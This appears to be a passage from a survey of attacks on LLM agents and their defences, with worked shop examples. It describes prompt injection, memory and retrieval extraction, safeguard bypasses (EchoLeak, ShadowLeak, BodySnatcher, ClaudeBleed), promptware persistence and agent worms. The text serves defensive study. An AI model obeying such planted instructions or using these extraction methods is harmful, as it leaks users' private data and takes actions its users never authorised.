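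A more thorough approach is to rewrite the documents before anyone can search them, so that attackers can't copy the original wording, though the rewritten documents would still contain the facts. Qi and colleagues found that SAGE, one such method, limited copying more than summaries or the system block did. They estimated that it would cost $217 for about 112,000 medical conversations and $6,097 for about 517,000 company emails, and take more than ten days in each case.

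### Agent memory and private details

An agent's memory can leak in the same way, since the agent searches it much as it searches documents. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack that targets earlier users' requests. MEXTRA asks specifically for those requests, because asking for everything in the model's input works poorly against an agent, whose input also contains tool descriptions and other instructions. The attack has the agent deliver the requests through its normal actions. For example, an online shopping agent can type them into a search box.

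The researchers tested the attack on a medical-records agent and a shopping agent, each with 200 stored requests. Thirty attack messages recovered 50 requests from the first and 26 from the second. Agents that retrieved more records at a time leaked more, as did those that compared requests by spelling instead of by meaning. The medical agent leaked 31 requests with 50 in memory. With 500 in memory it leaked 59, which was a smaller share.

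These agents kept all users' records in one memory. As the researchers acknowledge, a separate memory for each user would have limited attackers to their own records. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Isolated but Exposed* that production systems now separate users' memories and that this blocks this kind of attack, though their own method, SPORE, extracts memory through a malicious tool.

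*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, April 2026) describes an unrelated attack with the same name, which targets a single private detail in the agent's context, such as a phone number or a bank account number. Because models often refuse to disclose such details, the attacker presents the detail as harmless and has the model write it out with a small random alteration. The attacker then reverses the alteration, which leaves a short list of candidates to try one by one. In a second version, the attacker also uses the probabilities that some model providers return for alternative tokens, and can often work out the detail without guessing.

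Cui and colleagues ran the attack on 560 privacy scenarios and counted a success if the correct value was among at most 20 candidates.

| Model | MEXTRA, one attempt | Spore, one attempt | MEXTRA, five attempts | Spore, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 70% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 69% | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1% | 61% | 5% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 3% | 35% | 12% | 63% |

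The attacker needed 5.45 guesses on average, few enough to get past many systems that lock an account after repeated errors. A safety model that Cui and colleagues used as a detector gave the attack an average risk rating of about 11 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for MEXTRA. A defence designed against prompt injection reduced the attack's success rate from 35 to 3 per cent on Qwen3.6-Plus, but only from 69 to 66 per cent on GPT-5.4.

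The attack matters only where the context contains somebody else's details. A shop customer who extracts her own phone number gains nothing. Assistants that several people share, or that read planted instructions, are more exposed, and Cui and colleagues suggest that attackers could adapt the method to prompt injection. They recommend filtering the agent's output as a remaining mitigation. A filter that searches replies for the exact number would miss an altered version, so it would also have to recognise near matches.

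### What limits copying

Limiting the number of questions per account helps because coverage grows with the number asked. In the idealised store of 1,000 passages, an account with 50 questions would obtain about 14 per cent. Ten such accounts would together obtain 78 per cent, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the operator controls who can open an account. Returning one passage per question instead of three would cut the yield of 500 questions from 78 to 39 per cent, but honest users would get answers based on less material. Neither measure does much against Cui and colleagues' attack, which can succeed with a single question.

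Shorter quotations make the copy less exact, but attackers can still collect facts over many answers. Zang and colleagues found that a filter for overlapping text made ToolSiphon less effective but did not prevent extraction. Losing a paraphrase of the right fix to a competitor harms the troubleshooting vendor nearly as much as losing the original ticket.

Detecting systematic questioning looks more promising than judging questions one at a time. Zang and colleagues call for defences based on how much a user has received over a series of answers, though they did not test one. An operator could count the distinct records each account has obtained. The medical comparison suggests this would separate ToolSiphon from ordinary users fairly well, since ToolSiphon reached twice as many records as the expert questions did in the same number of attempts. A real specialist who uses the service all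 day might still look suspicious, and a copier could spread the questions over several accounts.

Leaving sensitive records out of what the agent can retrieve protects them whatever the attacker asks. A vendor whose tickets are the product can't leave out the tickets, but it can remove customers' names and passwords from them before indexing. The shop can remove its internal notes from the help-article search. It can also have order lookup return only the delivery status when a customer asks where a parcel is, so the address and phone number never enter the model's input.

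## Using an agent's permissions to reach other people's data

A customer who copies a shop's help pages takes only what she is allowed to read. If she gets the shop's agent to show her someone else's order, the agent is a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. This problem is decades older than language models.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and named it as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler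 had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each one inadequate. If the compiler refused to write to the billing file by name, it would still overwrite other sensitive files. If it refused to write to the whole directory, it would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. The code that wrote the output had been correct, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using.

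Tymshare's first remedy was a system call that let the compiler choose between its own permissions and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of permissions. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for her output file instead of the file's name. She could not give it a capability for the billing file because she would not have one.

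Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that p holds. A user U and a deputy D produce a confused deputy when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

A user sends the agent a request, and the agent performs an operation on a resource as a result. The user's intent doesn't matter, so the definition covers a customer who mistypes her email address and sees a stranger's order.

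Taken literally, the definition would also cover every legitimate lookup in the shop, because customers have no database login. Gallo avoids this by including in Priv(U) both the operations U can perform directly and those U is entitled to cause. A customer is entitled to have the agent read her own orders but not anyone else's.

### One query under two identities

Suppose the shop's table holds four orders. Ana placed 5001 and 5003, Ben placed 5002 and Carla placed 5004. Ana opens the chat window and gets the agent to run three queries.

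| Query | Rows under the service account | Rows under Ana's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with Ana's email address | 5001, 5003 | 5001, 5003 |
| Orders with Ben's email address | 5002 | None |
| All orders | 5001, 5002, 5003, 5004 | 5001, 5003 |

The right-hand column comes from a row-level rule, a condition that the database adds to every query on the table. Here, the order's customer number must match the logged-in customer's. The second query can then return only orders that have Ben's email address and belong to Ana, and there are none. The database returns the same rows even if Ana has persuaded the model to break every instruction in its system prompt.

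When a shop's agent looks up orders, the customer number has to come from the login. If the model supplied the number as an argument to the lookup tool, one customer could persuade it to fill in another's. Guests who buy without an account have no login, so the shop could send a code to the address on the order and open the order only to someone who enters it.

### When the model writes the query

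Order lookup runs one query that a developer wrote, but other agents write their own SQL to answer a user's question. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) studied web applications that do this through LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. It found them highly susceptible to prompt-to-SQL injection, in which a user's message makes the model write a harmful query, and proposed four defences that developers could add to LangChain.

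Three years later, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the same weakness in a chatbot whose database login can run any type of SQL statement on any table. The software has the model fill in a template, extracts the SQL from the result and runs it on the database. An outside visitor can therefore use that login by giving the chatbot instructions in plain language, without knowing any SQL.

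Parameterised queries can't fix this, because here the model writes the SQL command itself. A read-only login would stop the model's queries from changing or deleting data, but they could still read everyone's records. The row-level rule gives better protection because the database applies it to every query. In some designs, though, the software identifies the customer to the database through a setting that SQL commands can change. The software must then prevent the model's SQL from changing that setting.

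### What the frameworks check

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), the independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check of this kind in three standard agent frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code and traced a model's tool call to the point where it takes effect.

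LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let the developer choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. By default, none of the three decides whether a particular call is permissible given the values in it. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes the model's arguments on. Stripe's toolkit restricts the types of action and what the payment key can access, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplied. A check on form accepts an attacker's account number because it has the same form as the merchant's.

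To confirm this, Mellafe Zuvic set up an imitation merchant system and gave LangChain a prepared tool call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed it, and a companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. Separate trials on 27 models indicate how often a model might make such a call. When planted text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, the 12 cheaper models attempted it 60 per cent of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19 per cent.

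Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each tool call against a policy that the operator wrote and the model cannot alter. The tool must be on the policy's list, restricted arguments must have approved values, and payments must stay under a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents accidental repetition. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails these checks. In tests, it stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and allowed all ten legitimate calls. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because checking whether NaN is greater than the ceiling returns false.

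In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by running it, and about the CrewAI and AutoGen frameworks by reading their code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, but their finding agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. The shop's developers have to add the check themselves, and may not realise they need to.

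### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee through the software's chat agent. He named the flaw BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from other programs, such as Slack, so that employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. It uses a secret to check that the other program is genuine, and it must also identify the employee who is writing. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added new connections of this type that used the same secret at every customer. These connections matched each message to an employee by email address, without requiring a password or second factor.

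By itself, this flaw did limited damage. An outsider could message the support staff in an employee's name, but the reply went to an address they did not control. The AI agents made the flaw serious, because an internal workflow could start any active agent, even one the organisation had never deployed. Every customer had received an example agent that could create records in any table. Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new user account and give it the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation each time, and although Costello couldn't see the question, he sent his approval and the agent carried on. He could then reset the new account's password and log in with full access.

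AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems a week later by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January 2026 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence at that time that anyone had exploited it.

MITRE's record classes the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the example agent. But running the agent with only the user's permissions would not have helped, because the user it appeared to be serving was an administrator. A row-level rule also depends on the login being genuine. The shop makes a smaller version of ServiceNow's mistake when it accepts an email address as enough to open an order. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor before linking an outside user to an account, which would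 have stopped Costello from impersonating the administrator. It also advises organisations to review new agents before release and switch off unused ones.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude operate a user's browser, including on sites where the user is logged in. In late April 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw, ClaudeBleed, that let any other extension, even one with no special permissions, give Claude instructions. Claude for Chrome trusted any script running on the claude.ai website without checking whose it was.

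In May, Anthropic responded by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Other extensions could no longer write their own instructions, but Manifold Security found that they could still start the fixed tasks. Claude's extension started a task when it detected a click on a certain part of the claude.ai page. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension did not check the mark. The Hacker News (2026) confirmed this by inspecting the version current in July.

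By default, Claude asks the user for approval before it acts, so a forged click only opens a dialogue box. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs at once. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 under the default setting and 9.6 under "Act without asking". Manifold demonstrated starting the task, but an attacker would need a further step to obtain what Claude then read. The faulty code is in the extension, so the flaw exists whichever Claude model the user selects.

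Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying weakness under ClaudeBleed, which it described as still open. By 14 July, eight versions later, the code had not changed and Anthropic had not responded publicly to the findings. Manifold's proposed fix is a single line of code that rejects clicks from scripts.

In Gallo's terms, the other extension is U, Claude's extension is D, and the resource is the user's mailbox. The approval box is the main protection, and it works better here than in ServiceNow's case because it appears on the real user's screen. In BodySnatcher, the request for confirmation went back into the conversation that Costello was writing.

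### Tokens issued on the user's behalf

An agent that calls several services must tell each one which user it is working for. Many systems use on-behalf-of tokens for this, and the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard of 2020 defines how software obtains them.

In the shop, Ana logs in and the login service issues a token that identifies her. Before the agent's software queries the orders, it sends this token to a token service, along with proof of its own identity. The token service returns a new token that names Ana as the customer and the agent as the party acting for her. This token only allows reading orders and expires after a few minutes. The order service checks the signature and expiry time, takes Ana's customer number from the token and applies the row-level rule. The token never enters the model's context, because the software attaches it to the call.

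The agent can then do only what all three parties allow:

Priv(Ana) ∩ Priv(agent) ∩ scope of the token

The refund tool, for example, is outside the token's scope, even if Ana is entitled to a refund and the agent is allowed to pay one. A stolen token is useful only briefly if it expires quickly.

Gallo points out a gap in any system that checks only whether the caller holds a valid token. An agent that serves Ana and Ben at the same time holds a token for each. If a software fault or a deceived model causes it to use Ben's token for Ana's request, the token is still valid, so the order service returns Ben's orders. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with its two authorities. Gallo's solution is to tie every call to the request that caused it, so that a token from one customer's conversation doesn't work in another's. He proves that this rules out the confused deputy, but he assumes that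 nobody can forge the tie and leaves its construction to other work.

### Policies for each task

On-behalf-of tokens limit an agent to the user's permissions, which may still be far more than a task needs. An employee who asks an assistant to summarise one email may also have permission to send payments. Progent, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses software to check each tool call against a policy for the agent's privileges. The set of permitted actions can only shrink during the task unless the user approves more.

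*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system closer to Hardy's capabilities. The agent proposes a tool call and states its purpose, and a policy engine outside the model applies seven checks. These include whether the policy allows that purpose for that tool, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether it holds a forbidden combination of permissions. If the call passes, the engine issues a signed token for that action in that session. A separate gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds, covers one payment, and requires the agent to have permission to check the balance.

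AgentCap also checks where arguments came from. The policy marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap rejects any value for them that appears only in untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to pay a landlord, a planted note in a transaction record can't add a new recipient.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score t for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, and every refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, so it falls to 0.56 after one anomaly, 0.39 after two and 0.27 after three. With the default settings, the agent loses its write permissions after the second anomaly and all permissions after the third. Each normal action raises the score by 0.01 × (1 − t), so recovering from a single anomaly takes about 79 normal actions. An attacker therefore has few chances to probe the policy, though a badly written policy could shut out an honest user's agent just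 as quickly.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which contain text planted to divert an agent from its user's request. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
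| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced utility by 3 to 12 points, and Progent reduced it by more. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 68 per cent of tasks without an attack and 60 per cent under attack, compared with 78 and 75 per cent for AgentCap. In this comparison a model wrote Progent's policies from each task, and they often blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand from the benchmarks' tool and task descriptions, then froze them before the tests. That is fair practice, but a real operator can't read all its users' requests in advance. The attacks came from the benchmarks and were not tuned against AgentCap.

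Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to write something in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others exploited arguments the policy failed to mark as sensitive, or text it failed to mark as untrusted.

AgentCap would not stop Ana either, because it treats the user's own request as trusted. If she types Ben's email address herself, the address passes the check on where the argument came from. Benchmarks that test planted text don't measure this, because the user in them is always honest. The shop would also need the row-level rule.

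### Passing limits on to other agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. The shop's agent might ask a delivery agent to trace Ana's parcel. If the shop's agent passes on its own login, the delivery agent can read every order, and so can anyone who compromises it.

Gallo's rule is that permissions may only shrink along the chain. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges at step i, then

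Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

at every step, so the last agent can do nothing that the original request did not allow. AgentCap applies a strict version of this. An agent that delegates a token must keep the same action and resource, may not increase the number of calls or the time remaining, and must reduce the number of further handovers. In Suresh and Gao's small controlled tests, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to enlarge delegated permissions or use them in another session. The delivery agent in the shop would get permission to read order 5001 for a short time.

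Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much a broker that issues a narrower token at each handover reduces the damage a compromised sub-agent can do. They simulated 2,000 random delegations in an organisation with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions when each agent passed on its login, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. They acknowledge that the 8,100 reflects only the size of the simulation. Their more useful result is that the average with the broker does not grow with the organisation. Each check took under three millionths of a second on a laptop.

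The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, but it accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could impersonate the agent the token belonged to. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks they examined or tested it with a live model. They found that the frameworks don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. The MCP authorisation rules of July 2026 don't require this narrowing either, though they tie each token to one server and provide for short lifetimes.

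### Data the user may lawfully see

All these remedies are based on the user's permissions, so they can't prevent misuse within those permissions. A subscriber who copies a troubleshooting database one answer at a time never exceeds hers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limiting how much an agent may gather over many calls as one of the main unsolved problems. AgentCap's budgets limit the number of calls on each token, but a single call can return many records.

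The victim may also be the agent's own user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for an agent's action: it must pursue an objective the user authorised, actually serve that objective, follow instructions only from authenticated sources, and respect the permissions on the data. Row-level rules and on-behalf-of tokens address the last condition. Suppose a user may read her own calendar but not a colleague's. If a web page instructs her agent to read her calendar, the permission check passes because she has access, even though the instruction came from an unauthenticated source.

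The risk is greatest with users who have broad permissions. A support manager at the shop may need to see every order, so the row-level rule returns all of them to her agent. If that agent reads the planted gift note, the injected instructions could reach the whole table using her valid token, instead of only the two orders they would reach in Ana's session.

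## Instructions planted in the material an agent reads

The shop's support manager is allowed to open every order, so a permission check won't stop her agent from opening orders on an outsider's instructions. The outsider only has to put those instructions in something the agent will read while working for her.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack, indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running code of unknown origin. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built with GPT-4.

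### One email through the shop's agent

Suppose the manager's agent has a fourth tool that reads the support mailbox. An attacker emails the shop a complaint about a late parcel. The email includes a paragraph asking whoever handles it to collect recent customer records and forward them to an outside address. The next morning, the manager asks her agent to summarise the day's complaints.

| Step | Text the software adds to the model's input | Who wrote it | What the model produces next |
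|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request for a summary | The manager | A call to read the mailbox |
| 2 | Twelve emails | Eleven customers and the attacker | A call to order lookup for all of this month's orders |
| 3 | The order records | The shop's own database | A call to send an email containing the records |
| 4 | Confirmation that the email went out | The mail service | The summary the manager asked for |

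The attack happens at step 2. Without the planted paragraph, the model would have looked up the orders that customers complained about, or just written the summary. After that step, the software works correctly. It runs the lookup with the manager's permissions, and the mail tool sends what it receives. Microsoft (2025) makes the same point about its own products in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, writing that these attacks rely on the application having the same access as its user. The manager gets a normal summary and may never see the calls in between.

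Microsoft says that a plain text file, a tool result, an image or a recording can carry planted instructions. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who leave instructions on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email them to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or trick a user into pasting them into a chat. In their tests, text invisible to a person looking at a web page still reached the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They also found that a model might pursue a goal described only in general terms, so an attacker doesn't always have to spell out each step.

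Step 2 usually fails, as it did in the tests by Ye and colleagues. But an attacker can use one web page against a thousand agents at no extra cost, and even a 2 per cent success rate would divert 20 of them on average.

Prompt injection vulnerabilities are harder to define than ordinary software bugs because operators put text into a model's input to influence its output, and emails are full of legitimate requests. Microsoft therefore counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend, and not if it only changes the style of a summary.

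### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside an organisation can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data through it by emailing an employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Itay Ravia, who worked on it, gives the finders' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

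The attack began with an ordinary-looking email that had no attachment or malicious code. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot searches the user's data for passages relevant to the question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many everyday office subjects. In their tests, Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics.

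Copilot's input now held the attacker's email alongside the internal documents it had retrieved for the employee. The email instructed the model to include the most sensitive information from that input in its answer, in a form that would send it to the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few permissions that uses a more privileged one to reach protected files, as Hardy's user did with the compiler.

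In EchoLeak, unlike the shop example, the attacker changed Copilot's answer and did not need an extra tool call. The attacker could therefore take anything already in Copilot's input, including the chat history, but the employee's questions largely determined what that input contained.

Four safeguards failed along the way.

| Safeguard | What it should have done | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
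| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from answers | It didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
| Browser restriction on images | Load images only from approved addresses | One approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses |
| Source references | Show the user which items an answer drew on | The email told the model not to mention it |

The classifier's failure is harder to repair than the link and image failures, which were ordinary software flaws. Ravia explains that planted instructions can cover almost any subject, in almost any tone or language, and that good training data for detecting them is scarce.

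Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" vulnerability in a major AI application, because the browser loads images without the user clicking. The employee still had to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the incident, assumes a victim who asks it something at least occasionally. Willison, in a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, because Ravia's claim is that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at the malicious item or tightly limited what could leak.

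Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made initial repairs in April and deployed a full fix on its servers in May, and both companies publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia says no setting available to their administrators could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the kinds of links and images used in the attack from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts, which would block the attacker's route into Copilot but make its answers less complete.

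Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to the public record reproduced in GCVE's vulnerability database (2025). Microsoft assumed that an attacker could affect systems beyond the faulty component and alter some data, while the US database assumed neither. The record lists no known exploitation, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers would have found this hard to check, because the stolen data left in a request to a Microsoft address.

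*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, that would have left even less evidence. ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a URL containing data from them. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in all their repeated tests.

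### Promptware

An injection can have effects long after the first reply. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that planted instructions now behave like malware, and call them promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, adapting a model that security teams use for conventional intrusions.

| Stage | What it achieves | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
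| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's input | The manager's agent reads the complaint |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or its operator forbids | The text presents the forwarding as an approved check |
| Reconnaissance | The attacker's text has the model examine its surroundings | The agent works out which tools and records it can reach |
| Persistence | The instructions outlast the session | The agent saves them in its memory as a standing rule |
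| Command and control | The attacker can change the instructions later | The agent regularly reads a web page for new ones |
| Lateral movement | The instructions reach other agents or users | The agent copies them into its replies to customers |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | The order records leave the shop |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. An attacker who already knows the product, for example, doesn't need reconnaissance. "Privilege escalation" has an unusual meaning in this framework. The agent gains no new permissions at that stage, and the attacker only gets the language model to use existing permissions in ways it would otherwise tend to refuse.

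Planted instructions can persist in two ways, which differ in how reliably the instructions return. Text in an email, shared document or calendar invitation returns only when a search retrieves it, as in EchoLeak. Text in an agent's long-term memory can return in every session, because the software loads some kinds of memory at the start of each one. In September 2024 a researcher showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep leaking the user's later conversations. In Microsoft's hypothetical example of a delayed effect, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, and weeks later an AI assistant strongly recommends a particular cloud supplier. By then the executive has forgotten the click and has no reason to connect the two.

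In 2023, Greshake and colleagues suggested that an attacker could copy an injection into an assistant's memory, or plant a short instruction that made the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. An October 2024 demonstration combined the two ideas by storing an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands, so the attacker could change the agent's task without planting anything again. Brodt and colleagues found only one other case of such remote control, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot. In several other cases, the injection made the agent install conventional malware, which then ran independently of the model.

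An injection can also take effect later. Some agents make a plan before they read any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a step to it. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions that tell the agent to act when the user next sends some ordinary message. When that message arrives, the agent makes a new plan with the planted text already in its input.

### Spread between agents

An assistant that both reads and sends email can carry instructions from one mailbox to the next. In March 2024, researchers built a worm, Morris II, that spread this way. Its email made the receiving assistant copy the instructions into outgoing messages, and the recipients' assistants could then store and retrieve them in turn. Later demonstrations spread instructions between cooperating agents, and one, AgentHopper, spread them between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

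A rough calculation shows what such a worm needs. Suppose an infected assistant sends copies to k people who have assistants of their own, and each copy takes effect with probability p. Each infection then causes

k × p

new infections on average, and the worm keeps growing only if this is above 1. With 20 recipients and a 2 per cent success rate the result is 0.4, so the worm dies out. At 10 per cent it is 2, and the number of infections doubles with each round until the worm runs out of new targets. Modest improvements in models' resistance could therefore make a large difference to spread, even though they would not protect any one user completely. An attacker who tuned the text for a popular assistant would push p the other way.

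### Counting the documented cases

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in their summary that "at least twenty-one" reached four or more stages, but in their introduction they give at least fifteen. The lower number may cover only 2025 and January 2026, when there were fifteen such cases. Their breakdown by period adds up to 22, of which 13 had four stages and nine had five, the most in any case.

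| Period | Cases | With four or more stages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% |

Most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on three cases. The later increase is small for samples of this size. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, which may favor attacks with many stages because those attract attention.

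Twenty of the 36 entries, including EchoLeak, list data theft as an outcome, but many are demonstrations by researchers on their own accounts. Brodt and colleagues count a November 2024 case as the first real financial loss, when someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into paying out $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That was a direct injection, made in a public contest that invited people to try. The list is good evidence of what planted instructions can do in real products, but weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

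Brodt and colleagues also assess defences against the later stages, though these are their judgements and they did not measure the defences. An agent can ask its user before it writes to long-term memory, although users sometimes approve the wrong thing. Regularly resetting an agent's stored state limits how long an infection lasts but loses much of the benefit of memory. Software can compare outgoing messages with incoming ones to detect copied instructions, but it catches them only after the first assistant has taken them in. The shop's agent needs to remember very little, so a simpler option there is to store only fixed fields, such as an order number and whether the complaint is still open, which leave no room for a planted paragraph.

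### Attempts outside the laboratory

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases, Google's Gemini model then judged whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the remainder. Most of the initial matches were harmless, since articles and research papers about prompt injection quote examples of it.

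Much of what remained was not criminal either. Some website owners had planted pranks that changed an assistant's tone, or guidance on how to summarise their pages. Others tried to get AI tools to recommend their businesses, or to keep the tools away. One site led AI visitors to a page that never finished loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data, and says these looked less sophisticated than the rest. It gave the example of a website author running an experiment. Google saw no significant use of the advanced exfiltration techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

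The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The search also missed most social media, which Common Crawl does not collect, and any injection that avoided the usual phrases. It did not cover email, which is how EchoLeak arrived.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion in March 2026. It describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized" and counts 22 techniques that attackers had used to write or hide instructions on live websites. Its main case was a scam advertisement for military glasses, found in December 2025, whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against a deployed ad checker. It rates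 the severity of attacks by what the attacker requests, because defenders have little information about which attempts succeed. A planted request for a company's contact list therefore counts as critical whether or not any agent complied.

Forcepoint also found ten sets of instructions on live websites, which its researcher Mayur Sewani describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Their aims included committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, which give access to online services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes his view that the impact depends on the agent's privileges, so a browser assistant that can only summarise carries little risk. Zscaler documented two campaigns, covered in the magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.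 One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages.

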